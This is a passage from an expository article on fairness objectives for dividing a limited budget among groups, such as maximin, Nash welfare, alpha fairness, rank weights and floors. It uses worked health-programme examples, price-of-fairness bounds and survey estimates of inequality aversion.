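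| Total reward | 10 / 0 | 1,100 | 0.01 | 1,100.01 |

If the values are measured in healthy months, the maximin planner passes up 1,000 months for group 1 to give group 2 a tenth of a month, or about three days. A larger budget increases the loss, because group 2 would need 9,999 units to reach 100, so any budget up to that size goes entirely to group 2.

The loss in points is (C − ε) × B, which is 999.9 here and grows without limit as C rises. As a share of the highest total, it is

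(C − ε)B / [C(B + 1) + ε]

which is always less than B/(B + 1). With 10 units this ceiling is 10/11, or about 91%, and the example comes very close to it. The ceiling exists because group 1 has C points without any help, which is 1/(B + 1) of the most it could reach.

With a small change to the example, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100% as C grows, even if the budget stays at 10. If V_1(b) = 1 + Cb, group 1 starts at 1 instead of 100, but this is still more than group 2 can reach. Maximin then gives (1, 0.11) and the total-reward objective gives (1,001, 0.01), so maximin loses 99.9% of the highest total.

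Killian and colleagues correctly add that the maximin outcome in their example can be arbitrarily unequal as well as arbitrarily inefficient, but every other split is more unequal. Group 1 has about 900 times as much reward as group 2 under maximin and 110,000 times as much under the total-reward objective. The Gini index is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.499 and 0.500, because 0.5 is the highest value it can take with two groups.

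### From no response to a slight one

The loss also depends on whether the worst-off group responds slightly or not at all. Suppose group 1 has value 1 + εb, group 2 has value 2 + b, and the planner can divide 5 units in any proportion. Leximin gives these results:

| Response of group 1 (ε) | Units for group 1 | Values (group 1 / group 2) | Total | Share of highest total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
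| 0 | 0 | 1 / 7 | 8 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.05 / 2 | 3.05 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 / 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 / 3 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 / 4 | 8 | 0% |

The rows, read from bottom to top, show group 1 getting more budget as its response gets weaker. When ε is above 0 but no more than 0.2, group 1 gets all 5 units, because even the whole budget cannot lift it above group 2's starting level of 2. When ε is exactly 0, group 1 gets no budget.

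With a margin of error of 0.02, a planner cannot tell a response of 0 from a response of 0.01, yet the two estimates lead to opposite allocations. Treating every response below some threshold as zero only moves the jump in the allocation to that threshold.

Maximizing total reward can also switch the whole budget from one group to another, which happens here when ε passes 1. But both allocations have the same total at that point, so a planner who slightly misjudges ε loses very little total reward. A mistake near zero also makes little difference to the maximin objective, since group 1 ends at 1 instead of 1.05. However, group 2 ends at either 7 or 2, and that difference does not affect the maximin objective.

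### How much of the total a fair rule can lose

Economists and computer scientists measure such losses with the *price of fairness*:

price of fairness = 1 − (total under the fair rule) / (highest possible total)

In the invented diabetes programme, the maximin split yields 160 healthy months and the best split yields 190, so the loss is about 16%. The loss might be higher if measured against a single pooled budget instead of the best fixed split.

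Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, proved limits on the price for two rules. One is max-min fairness. The other is *proportional fairness*, which selects an outcome from which no switch produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. If the set of achievable outcomes is convex, as defined below, this is the outcome with the highest product of group values, or Nash welfare. For n groups, the price is at most

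- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness.

The max-min limit is tight, meaning that some cases reach it. The proportional limit is tight only when n is a perfect square, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact limit for other numbers of groups.

| Groups | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness (2011 limit) | Proportional fairness (exact limit) |
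|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

A construction from that paper shows how five groups can reach the max-min limit. Suppose five clinics share one unit of budget, and each can score at most 1 point. Three of them each need a third of a unit to score it, and the other two each need the whole unit. A planner who maximises the total funds the three cheaper clinics and gets 3 points.

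Maximin gives every clinic a third of a point. Each cheaper clinic needs a ninth of a unit of the budget to reach this, and each costly one needs a third. The total is 1.67 points, 44% below the highest possible total. Proportional fairness gives each clinic a fifth of the budget, which brings the cheaper clinics to 0.6 points each and the costly ones to 0.2. The total is 2.2 points, a loss of 27%. Switching from this split to the one with the highest total would raise three clinics by 67% each and lower two by 100% each, so the percentage gains and losses cancel out.

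### What the limits assume

These limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning that any average of two achievable combinations of group values is also achievable. This holds if the budget is divisible and each extra unit adds no more to a group's value than the one before. The second is that every group could reach the same maximum if it had the whole budget.

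The second assumption fails in the example with C and ε, where the maximums are 1,100 and 0.11. *Tight Bounds* explains that the assumption is harmless when utilities only express preferences, because the planner can then rescale each one freely. It is not harmless when utilities measure something meaningful in itself, such as years of healthy life gained from a transplant or healthy months in a diabetes programme.

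When the groups' maximums differ, both papers follow Kalai and Smorodinsky and define max-min fairness by each group's share of its own maximum. Their limits on the loss of efficiency in this case therefore don't apply to maximin reward, which compares the groups' reward levels. With V_1(b) = 1 + Cb, the loss from maximin reward can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even though there are only two groups and the set of outcomes is convex.

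The share version loses at most 1 − 1/n of the highest total when the set of achievable outcomes is convex. Averaging the n outcomes in which one group gets the whole budget gives each group at least 1/n of its maximum, so the share version also gives each group at least that much. Its total is therefore at least 1/n of the sum of the maximums, and no outcome can exceed that sum.

Proportional fairness has the same guarantee. Let u be the proportionally fair outcome, with total U, and let y be any other achievable outcome. By definition, the ratios y_i/u_i add up to at most n. Each u_i is at most U, so the total of y is at most nU.

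*Tight Bounds* proves that the loss under both rules can come arbitrarily close to this limit, which is 50% for two groups, 80% for five and 90% for ten. In the worst cases, one group could achieve a lot and the others almost nothing. With nine groups, the limit for proportional fairness rises from 44% when the maximums are equal to nearly 89% when one group's maximum is far larger than the rest. The loss therefore depends as much on inequality in what the groups could achieve as on the number of groups.

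The losses can be even larger when the set is not convex, as in the model of fixed-size blocks that Nicosia and colleagues study. Suppose two departments share a machine for a day, and each department's value is the time it uses. The first has one job that takes the whole day and another that takes 1% of it. The second has only one job, which also takes 1% of the day.

Running the long job uses the whole day. Maximin selects the two short jobs and leaves 98% of the day unused. The share version does too, although it could never lose more than half if the set were convex. No outcome is proportionally fair here, because when the two short jobs are replaced by the long one, one department gains 9,900% and the other loses only 100%.

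Nicosia and colleagues regard such cases as unrealistic and show that the limits on the loss fall sharply if every block is small. For example, if no job takes more than a tenth of the day, maximin and the share version each lose at most a tenth of the highest total. But their model values every hour of machine time equally for both departments, so the result covers only losses caused by indivisible blocks. Small blocks would not reduce the loss that occurs when one group barely responds to extra budget.

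All these figures are worst cases, and a particular programme may lose much less. *Tight Bounds* cites 2014 work by Dickerson and colleagues that found only a small loss of efficiency in the standard model of kidney exchange.

### Groups whose needs are hard to predict

A group can also appear unresponsive because the planner does not know which of its members would benefit. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies a planner who has a fixed number of places, such as specialist appointments, and a model that predicts each person's chance of having a condition. A group's value is the number of cases the planner finds in it divided by the group's size.

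They describe the difference in information using what they call tail dominance. One group has tail dominance over another if, at every threshold above a certain level, at least as large a share of its members as of the other group's have a predicted risk above that threshold. This can happen when the condition is equally common in both groups but one group has better medical records, so the model can pick out its high-risk members.

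In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 members each, and 100 people in each group are ill. In group 1, the model identifies 100 people who each have an 80% risk. In group 2, it can only assign everyone the same 10% risk. The clinic has 90 appointments.

| Rule | Appointments (group 1 / group 2) | Cases found (group 1 / group 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cases found | 90 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 72 |
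| Maximin | 10 / 80 | 8 / 8 | 16 |
| Proportional fairness | 45 / 45 | 36 / 4.5 | 40.5 |

An appointment in group 2 finds an eighth as many cases as one in group 1, so group 2 needs eight times as many appointments to get equal results. Maximin therefore sends most of the appointments to group 2, the group the planner knows less about, rather than giving both groups equal access. As a result, the clinic finds 78% fewer cases than it could have.

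Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this pattern is general. If one group has tail dominance and the predictions are accurate on average, max-min fairness gives the other group at least as many places per member. The same result holds for *equal opportunity* when the condition is equally common in both groups. This standard, common in machine learning, requires that people who have the condition get a place equally often in every group.

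They also prove a minimum loss for two groups of equal size. Suppose that, over the relevant range of thresholds, the share of members above the threshold is always higher in group 1 by at least η. Suppose also that fewer than η/4 of the members of either group have predicted risks within any interval of width β. Under some further technical conditions, max-min fairness then finds fewer cases per person than the best allocation, by at least

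ηβ/8 + ηβ²/(4t)

where t is the lowest predicted risk at which the planner still offers places in group 2. The second term grows as t falls, so the loss is greatest when the planner has to go far down the list in group 2.

In the clinic example, the loss approaches 100% as the condition becomes rarer. If each group had 100,000 members but still only 100 ill people, and the model still identified 100 people in group 1 with an 80% risk, an appointment in group 2 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a case. Maximin would give nearly all 90 appointments to group 2, and the expected number of cases found across both groups would be 0.18 instead of 72.

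The losses in Bachmat and Livni Navon's own simulations are smaller. In one simulation, both groups have about 23 cases per 10,000 people, the predictions vary much more in group 1, and there are places for 1% of the population. The best allocation gives every place to group 1.

| Rule | Share of places for group 1 | Cases found per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Most cases found | 100% | 1.6 |
| Proportional fairness | About half | 1.3 |
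| Max-min fairness | Slightly over a quarter | 1.1 |

Max-min fairness loses about 31% here and proportional fairness about 19%. In another simulation, with places for 15% of the population, max-min fairness finds 10.8 cases per 10,000 people and the best allocation finds 11.7, a loss of about 8%. More places probably help, but they may not explain the whole improvement, because the groups' predicted risks also differ between the two simulations.

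For two groups of equal size, Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that proportional fairness finds at least half as many cases as the best allocation, minus an allowance for errors in the predictions. In the clinic example it finds 40.5 cases out of 72, which is close to this limit. If the groups differ in size, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group that would gain places under the best allocation. If only a tenth of the population has good medical records, for instance, the guarantee may be as low as a tenth.

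They explain the difference between the two rules by splitting the proportional objective into two parts:

log(total cases found) − distance from equal results

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' shares of the population and their shares of the cases found. It is zero when the planner finds the same number of cases per person in every group. Under max-min fairness, any fall in the total is acceptable if it brings this distance to zero. Under proportional fairness, the penalty grows without limit as the total, or any group's share of it, falls towards zero.

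Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a new rule, *achievable equal opportunity*. For each group, they calculate how many cases the planner would find if that group got every place. The rule then requires the planner to find the same fraction of this number in every group. Cases that the planner could not have found no longer count against the allocation. In the clinic example, the achievable numbers are 72 and 9, so the rule gives each group 45 appointments, and the planner finds half of the achievable cases in each.

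With m groups, the rule keeps at least 1/m of the highest total, for much the same reason as the share version does on a convex set. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this bound cannot be improved in general. In their example, one of m equal groups benefits k times as much from each place as the others do, and the rule gives every group the same number of places. With five groups and k = 100, the rule keeps about 21% of the highest total, and this approaches 20% as k grows.

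Their model has a single round and a yes-or-no outcome, so its guarantees do not directly apply to patients whose condition changes over time. But the source of the loss matters to any planner who relies on predictions. Members of group 2 may benefit from an appointment as much as members of group 1. If a cheap test identified high-risk people in group 2 as well as the predictive model does in group 1, maximin would give each group 45 appointments and find 72 cases, with no loss.

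### The bottomless pit

The moral form of the efficiency objection is that maximin can require a programme to spend its whole budget on gains that hardly matter. Bioethicists call this the *bottomless pit* problem. Medicine can often do a little more for the worst-off patients at great expense, and a planner who must always put them first has to keep spending. One example is Harsanyi's case of an extremely costly treatment that slightly improves one person's condition.

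The objection is strongest when the people who miss out are also badly off. Suppose one group averages 1 healthy month a year and would have 11 if it received the budget. Another averages 0.9 and would have 0.95 with it. Maximin gives the budget to the second group, although the first is nearly as badly off and would gain 200 times as much per person.

The price of fairness measures every rule by the sum of the group values, but defenders of maximin can object that whether the sum is the right standard is part of the dispute. A loss in either the sum or the minimum doesn't by itself show that a split is wrong. In the example with C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the maximin split loses 10/11 of the highest possible total. The total-reward split loses 10/11 of the highest possible minimum, because it leaves the worst-off group at 0.01 when it could have had 0.11.

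A related defence is that one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. Rawls used this idea in his wider case against maximising the total. But someone who stays at 1 healthy month instead of having 11 is not compensated by a stranger's gain of 0.05 either.

Even people who reject total reward as the objective can find the maximin choice unacceptable. With the square-root weights of the priority view, the first group's gain still counts about 89 times as much as the second's. A planner who wants as many groups as possible to have at least three healthy months would also help the first group.

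Another reply is to keep the maximin form but compare groups by the fraction of its own maximum that each one reaches. In the example with C and ε, these fractions are (b_1 + 1)/11 and (b_2 + 1)/11, so the best split is 5 units each, whatever C and ε are. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the groups' values are then 600 and 0.06, and the loss falls from 91% to 45%. If instead V_1(b) = 1 + Cb, still with C = 100, the loss falls from 99.9% to about 48%.

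Whether this also removes the jump at zero response depends on how the planner defines the share. In the earlier example with values 1 + εb and 2 + b, if the planner compares V_g(b_g)/V_g(B), group 1 gets only about 0.3 of the 5 units when ε is 0.01, and its amount shrinks continuously to zero as ε does. If the planner first subtracts each group's value at zero budget from both parts of the ratio, group 1 gets half the budget for every positive ε, so the jump remains.

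Either way, the planner gives up the moral claim behind maximin reward, because a group at 0.06 and a group at 600 now count as equally well served.

A more practical reply is that a group may respond weakly because the programme is offering the wrong intervention. The number ε describes how a group responds to one form of help. Self-managers gain nothing from blood-sugar monitors partly because they dislike the technology, but they might respond to calls from a nurse. In the earlier table, an alternative that raised group 1's response from 0.01 to 0.5 would change the outcome from (1.05, 2) to (3, 3) and cut the loss from 62% to 25%.

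This reply gives the worst-off group a claim to better help rather than to more of the help that has failed. It also makes the bottomless pit depend partly on what the programme chooses to develop. But some conditions have no effective treatment, and a planner still has to divide this year's budget while others look for one. Maximin reward makes that search harder to fund, because it commits the whole budget to the existing intervention as long as the worst-off group gains anything from it. The model also has only two actions, so the planner cannot compare another monitor with a different kind of help unless someone adds that option.

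## Objectives that trade the worst-off group against the total

A planner can favour the worst-off group without giving it absolute priority. Some objectives give a group's gains more weight the worse off the group is. Other objectives maximise either the total reward or the worst-off group's reward and limit how far the other may fall.

### Nash welfare

For cases where no split can make the groups equal, Killian and colleagues suggest Nash welfare, the product of the group values:

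V_1(b_1) × V_2(b_2) × …

Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the group values. When extra budget raises a group from V to V + d, the sum of logarithms rises by log(1 + d/V), which depends only on the percentage gain. If each extra unit adds no more to a group's value than the one before, the planner can find the best split by giving each unit to the group whose value it would raise by the largest percentage.

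The earlier example with V_1(b) = 2b + 1, V_2(b) = 4(b + 1) and two units of budget has three possible splits.

| Units (group 1 / group 2) | Values | Product | Total | Objective that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 20 | 9 | Maximin |
| 1 / 1 | 3 / 8 | 24 | 11 | Nash welfare |
| 0 / 2 | 1 / 12 | 12 | 13 | Total reward |

The first unit would triple group 1's value or double group 2's, so it goes to group 1. The second would raise group 1's value by 67% or group 2's by 100%, so it goes to group 2. In the invented diabetes programme, Nash welfare also falls between the other two objectives. It selects 2 / 1 / 0, which gives the quick responders 80 healthy months and the slow responders 35.

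Nash welfare avoids the extreme result in the example with V_1(b) = C(b + 1) and V_2(b) = ε(b + 1). The product is Cε(b_1 + 1)(b_2 + 1), so C and ε scale every split's product by the same factor. The best split therefore gives each group half the budget, as in the share version.

But a barely responsive group gets half the budget there only because its value starts so close to zero that a tiny gain is a large percentage increase. Suppose instead that V_1(b) = 1 + 0.01b, V_2(b) = 2 + b and the planner has 5 units. Each unit raises group 1's value by at most 1%, while even the fifth unit raises group 2's value by 17%, from 6 to 7. Nash welfare therefore gives all 5 units to group 2 and none to group 1, the worst-off group.

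If the budget is divisible, group 1 gets some of it only when its response exceeds 1/7 of a point per unit. It gets one unit at a response of 0.2 and 2.5 units at 0.5. The Nash welfare allocation therefore doesn't jump at zero response, whereas the leximin allocation does.

Percentages depend on where the scale starts. In the table's example, if a more generous rating added 10 points to group 2, both units would go to group 1. In the bargaining problem that the mathematician John Nash studied in 1950, the product multiplies each side's gains over what it would have without an agreement. If the product here used gains over V_g(0) rather than levels, the barely responsive group would get half the budget instead of none.

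Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, point out that the usual justifications for Nash welfare assume that utilities cannot be compared between people. This assumption is strange for a programme that measures everyone's utility in healthy months. Under Nash welfare, an increase from 0.03 to 0.06 months counts as much as an increase from 300 to 600.

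### The bias towards small groups

Nash welfare also favours small groups. Suppose one group has 20 patients and another has 200. Each patient has two healthy months without a monitor, and a monitor adds three more. The group totals start at 40 and 400, so a monitor raises the small group's total by 7.5% and the large group's by 0.75%. If there are 11 monitors, all of them go to the small group, whose average rises to 3.65 months while the large group's stays at 2. Dividing each group's total by its size does not change this allocation, because it changes the product by the same factor for every split.

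Killian and colleagues correct for this in three steps:

1. Copy randomly chosen arms in the smaller groups until every group is as large as the largest.
2. Divide the budget among the enlarged groups by Nash welfare.
3. Scale the shares back in proportion to the groups' original sizes.

In the example, the enlarged groups are identical and get equal shares. Scaling back gives one monitor to the small group and ten to the large one, and both groups average 2.15 months.

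The correction assumes that if a group becomes C times as large, with arms of the same kind, and gets C times the budget, its value becomes roughly C times as high. Killian and colleagues report that their experiments support this conjecture, but they do not prove it.

For exact copies, the conjecture holds for the upper bound L_g. At any given prices, the contribution from the arms and the refund for the budget both grow by a factor of C, so the lowest bound does too. But the conjecture can fail for the true value. With one visit a day, the nurse in the earlier example could complete only one course among Ann, Ben and Cara. With two copies of each patient and two visits a day, she could complete three, not the two expected under the conjecture. Random copying adds another error because a draw from five patients can easily over-represent one of them. Both problems are worst in very small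 groups, which need the most copying.

A planner could instead multiply each group's logarithm by the number of patients in it. In the example, this also gives one group one monitor and the other ten, without any copying. The formula that Pardeshi and colleagues use for Nash welfare allows such weights.

### One exponent from the total to maximin

Nash welfare belongs to a family of objectives known as power means or alpha fairness, which the economist Anthony Atkinson used in 1970 to study inequality. The planner maximises

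sum over groups g of V_g^(1−α) / (1−α)

and uses the sum of logarithms when α = 1. An exponent of 0 gives total reward, 1 gives Nash welfare, and the result approaches maximin as α grows. The square-root weights used earlier for the priority view correspond to α = 1/2.

An extra point for a group at level V counts in proportion to V^(−α), so a point for a worse-off group at V_low counts (V_high / V_low)^α times as much as a point for a better-off group at V_high. If one group has half as much as another, a point for it counts twice as much when α is 1, four times as much when α is 2 and 32 times as much when α is 5.

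The next table applies several exponents to the diabetes programme and to the example with values 1 + 0.01b and 2 + b.

| α | Monitors (quick / slow / self-managers) | Units for the barely responsive group, out of 5 | Values in that example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 / 7 |
| 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 / 7 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 / 0 | 0 | 1 / 7 |
| 3 | 1 / 2 / 0 | 2.3 | 1.02 / 4.75 |
| 5.36 | 1 / 2 / 0 | 4.5 | 1.05 / 2.47 |
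| 10.95 | 1 / 2 / 0 | 5 | 1.05 / 2 |

An exponent α of 2 already produces the maximin split in the diabetes programme but gives the barely responsive group nothing. That group starts to receive budget when α passes about 2.4 and gets all of it when α passes about 7.1. Choosing α is difficult because, as Chen and Hooker say, it is unclear how to interpret the exponent in practice.

### What surveys imply for the exponent

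The last two exponents in the table come from surveys of the public. Health economists ask people to choose between programmes that help richer and poorer groups by different amounts, then work out which exponent fits their choices.

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, analysed the answers of 244 people to seven choices between two programmes. Before either programme, the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Programme A would add seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B would add three years for the richest and, in the first choice, eight for the poorest. The poorest group's gain under B then fell by one year with each choice, reaching two in the last. Someone who cared only about the total would switch to programme A once B gave the poorest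 fewer than seven years.

The median respondent still preferred B when it gave the poorest four years, but not when it gave them three. This person would therefore accept four fewer years for the richest in exchange for about half a year more for the poorest. That trade corresponds to an exponent of 10.95, which makes a small gain for the poorest fifth count about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest.

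Two American surveys used the same choices. *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports a median exponent of 12.12 among 1,290 people, and *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) reports 9.1 among 440. The median respondent switched at the same point in all three surveys, and the weight on the worse-off group is about seven in each. The exponents differ only because the researchers assumed different starting levels of health.

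Estimates from other countries vary widely. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) found a median exponent of 5.36 and a weight of 2.6. It also cites medians of 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia from surveys with a similar design. *Inequality Aversion in Health* (Horn, Norheim and Barra) found a median of 3.52 in Norway.

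These differences can matter for policy. In the English study's example of a fixed budget for bowel cancer screening, reminders for everyone would add 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, and reminders aimed at the most deprived would add 3,850. The targeted reminders are the better choice when the exponent exceeds 8, which is true of the English median but not the Dutch one.

Few respondents supported maximin itself.

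| | England | Netherlands | US (Shimamoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer gains for the better-off | 16% | 3% | 33% |
| Maximise total health | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Give extra weight to the worse-off | 51% | 73% | 21% |
| Maximin | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Would harm the worse-off to narrow the gap | 27% | 14% | 41% |

The last row refers to people who chose programme B even when it gave the poorest less than A did, a choice that maximin rules out. Most people in the American sample were at one extreme or the other, and only 8% gave the median answer, so an exponent of 9.1 describes very few of them.

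Some of the extreme answers may reflect confusion. The Dutch researchers tested how well people understood the task and found that 20% of those who did worst chose B every time, compared with 5% of those who did best. They kept only 472 of 1,101 respondents for their main estimates. The results also vary with the method. According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, experiments on how much money people would accept losing in a transfer from rich to poor imply an aversion to inequality close to zero, while choices between whole income distributions imply a much higher one.

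A planner also has to be careful about applying these exponents to other outcomes. Respondents compared lifetimes of 62 and 74 years, which differ by a factor of about 1.2, and neither survey asked about gaps as large as a factor of two. If one group has one healthy month a year and another has two, the Dutch exponent gives the first group's gains 41 times the weight, and the English exponent almost 2,000 times. Horn and colleagues asked the same people about two different starting distributions, and the resulting exponents did not convincingly agree, which suggests that no single exponent describes a person's views.

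A planner could use the surveyed weight instead of the exponent. In the example with values 1 + 0.01b and 2 + b, a weight of 2.6 or even 7 gives all the budget to group 2, because that group gains 100 times as much from each unit. The Dutch exponent, applied directly to the group values, gives 90% of the budget to group 1. The weight matches the survey question more closely, but only if the programme's groups differ in lifetime health about as much as the groups in the survey.

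A planner also cannot determine from the surveys which formula to use. Atkinson's formula depends on ratios, whereas one by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm depends on differences. Kolm's formula gives a group that is d years behind a weight of e^(αd). The English answers fit it with α = 0.15, so a group that is half a year behind gets a weight of only 1.08, whatever its starting level.

### Weights by rank

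The *generalised Gini* objective weights groups by their position in the ranking. The planner sorts the group values from lowest to highest and maximises

w_1 × (lowest value) + w_2 × (second-lowest value) + …

where no weight is larger than the one before it. Equal weights give total reward. Putting all the weight on the lowest value gives maximin, and making each weight vastly larger than the next gives leximin. If every weight is positive, the planner never wastes budget on a completely unresponsive group while another group could gain from it.

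In the example with outcomes (5, 4), (3, 8) and (1, 12), the planner's choice depends only on the ratio w_1/w_2. The planner chooses (1, 12) if the ratio is below 2, (3, 8) if it is between 2 and 3, and (5, 4) if it is above 3. In the example with the barely responsive group, group 1 is always the lowest and gains 0.01 for every point that group 2 loses. Group 1 gets none of the budget if the ratio is below 100 and all of it if the ratio is above 100.

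The main weakness is that a group's weight does not depend on how far behind it is. If one of two groups is at 50, the other gets the same weight at 1 as at 49. The planner must also choose a separate weight for each position in the ranking, and so must justify five ratios when there are six groups.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) studies the generalised Gini objective for a class of problems that includes restless bandits, treating each arm as a separate party. It proves that if all arms are identical, a planner can maximise this objective by maximising total reward with a policy that ignores the arms' labels.

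When arms are identical, the planner can take any policy and assign the arms' labels at random, which gives every arm the average expected reward. A score that gives more weight to the lowest values cannot exceed that average, so the policy with the highest average, with labels assigned this way, is also the best for the generalised Gini objective. The total and the worst-off therefore conflict only when arms differ in their starting states, responses or rewards. This result applies to expected rewards, and some arms will still do better than others by chance.

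### Floors and limits on the loss

A planner can also maximise the total while requiring every group to reach a floor, instead of weighting the groups. Most groups of participants in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose this kind of rule. In the diabetes programme, a floor of 35 healthy months leads to a split of 2 / 1 / 0. The slow responders get the one monitor they need to reach 35, and the quick responders get the other two. A floor of 50 leads to the maximin split.

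If the floor is too high, no split can satisfy it. In the example with values 1 + 0.01b and 2 + b, the barely responsive group can reach at most 1.05, so a floor of 1.1 is impossible. A floor of 1.05 takes the whole budget, and a floor of 1 takes none.

The planner can avoid impossible floors by setting the floor at a percentage of the highest achievable minimum. At 95%, the worst-off group is already above the floor without any units, so all 5 units go to group 2. But this frees little of the budget when the worst-off group starts near zero. In the example with C = 100 and ε = 0.01, meeting a 95% floor still takes about 9.5 of the 10 units.

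The opposite approach maximises the lowest group value while keeping the total above a set share of its maximum. The highest total in the diabetes programme is 190. If the planner must keep 90% of it, the best split is 2 / 1 / 0, with a total of 175. If 80% is enough, the maximin split is allowed.

This caps the other groups' loss, but the planner still gives up as much as the limit allows, however little the worst-off group gains. In the example with C and ε, a 90% limit gives about 1.1 units to group 2. Group 1 loses 110 points, and group 2 rises from 0.01 to 0.021.

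### Switching at a threshold

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, propose a rule that follows maximin until inequality passes a threshold Δ. For two groups, the planner maximises

2 × min(V_1, V_2) + Δ, if the values differ by at most Δ

V_1 + V_2, if they differ by more.

The two formulas agree when the gap is exactly Δ. Hooker and Williams have in mind a patient so hard to treat that equal health would require a great sacrifice from someone else. With the barely responsive group and Δ = 3, the outcome (1, 7) scores 8 and the maximin outcome (1.05, 2) scores 5.1, so the planner helps group 2. The maximin outcome scores higher only if Δ is above 5.9, and at that point all 5 units move to group 1 at once.

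The rule uses a large gap as a sign that equality would lower the total too much, but a gap can be large for other reasons. Suppose V_1(b) = 1 + 0.9b, V_2(b) = 10 + b, Δ = 3 and the budget is 5. Group 1 responds almost as well as group 2 but starts so far behind that every split leaves a gap of more than 3. Group 1 therefore loses its priority, and the planner maximises the total by choosing (1, 15). Giving the whole budget to group 1 would produce (5.5, 10), which lowers the total by only half a point.

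With more than two groups, the planner counts each group within Δ of the lowest as if it were at the lowest level, and every other group at its own value minus Δ. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) identifies a weakness in this rule. If the lowest group is at 20 and Δ is 30, a group at 45 could fall to 20 without changing the score.

The rule can even penalise a transfer that makes two groups more equal. Suppose Δ is 12 and the groups are at 0, 10 and 20. The score is 8, all from the third group. If the third group gives 5 points to the second, both are at 15 and contribute 3 each, so the score falls to 6. In *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, Chen and Hooker address the neglect of disadvantaged groups other than the worst-off by solving a sequence of problems. They settle the lowest value first, then the second-lowest,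 and so on, applying the threshold again at each step.

Chen and Hooker's guide also describes a reversed rule, which maximises the total until inequality becomes too great. In effect, a group's value counts only up to Δ above the lowest group's. This rule chooses (5.5, 10) in the example where group 1 starts far behind. But with the barely responsive group and Δ = 3, it gives group 1 almost 3 of the 5 units, which raises that group's value by 0.03, because group 2's value above about 4 no longer counts.

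### Who should set the number

Hooker and Williams accept that choosing Δ is a matter of judgement and that the people affected will probably disagree about it. They suggest working out the allocations for typical cases under several values of Δ and asking stakeholders which they prefer. The planner would then adopt the most popular or least objectionable value and use it for every later decision. This method would work equally well for choosing an exponent, a floor or a limit on the loss.

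Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, also prefer to set the exponent in advance. In their case study of airlines competing for landing slots, they argue that a rule that changed with each day's data would be unlikely to be accepted. They suggest using worst-case losses to guide the choice of exponent. For n parties, the share of the total that is kept in the worst case falls roughly as n^(−α/(α+1)), and the share of the best possible minimum falls roughly as n^(−1/α). The two fall at the same rate when α is about 1.6. However, these results assume that every party could reach the same maximum, which a barely responsive group cannot do.

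Surveys can reasonably test whether the public would accept a rule, but not whether the rule is just. People's answers can also reflect their own position. In the Dutch survey, respondents classed as selfish were more averse to inequality if they felt closer to the poorer group than to the richer one, while altruists showed no such pattern. This is a reason to agree on the number before anyone knows which groups it will favour.

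Researchers and ethicists from 12 countries who discussed these surveys at a 2024 workshop agreed that broad categories of answers are more reliable than exact estimates, and that researchers should explain the value judgements behind the numbers to decision-makers and the public (*Strengthening Methods and International Evidence on Health Inequality Aversion*, 2026). So a planner should be wary of copying an exponent such as 5.36 from a survey. The surveys support the broader claim that many people want to give the worse-off extra weight but not absolute priority.

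Floors and limits on the loss are easier to explain than exponents because they are in units patients and clinicians already use. Clinicians can say what three healthy months a year would mean for a patient, and a funder can say how much of the total it is willing to give up. A planner can also show them the full range of options, as *Modelling Effectiveness-Equity Trade-Offs in Public Service Delivery Systems* does for services with several branches. The diabetes programme has only three options worth showing. Raising the slow responders from 20 healthy months to 35 takes 30 months from the quick responders, and raising them from 35 to 50 takes another 30.

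## Results from simulations and learning algorithms

Killian and colleagues used three simulations to examine how much a maximin planner would give up in an ordinary programme, which worst-case examples do not show. The simulations covered an artificial case with five groups, a telehealth programme for mothers and a diabetes programme. Each compared maximin reward with Nash welfare, a Whittle index policy that aims for the highest total, random choice and no intervention. Every run lasted 20 rounds, and they averaged the results over 25 runs with different random seeds. They measured inequality by the Gini index of the group averages.

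### Two groups that do not respond

The artificial simulation is the five-group test case with 100 arms, in which actions help groups A, B and C but make no difference in D and E.

With 20 actions per round, Killian and colleagues report that maximin reward made rewards about 20 times as equal across groups as the total-reward policy did, and their size-corrected version of Nash welfare made them about 10 times as equal. The loss of total reward was almost negligible. With 33 actions, the maximin planner used many actions on groups D and E, and the loss became much larger. Nash welfare gave the extra actions to A, B and C instead, which kept total reward high and those three groups balanced. Without the size correction, Nash welfare gave far too many actions to group C, which has only five arms.

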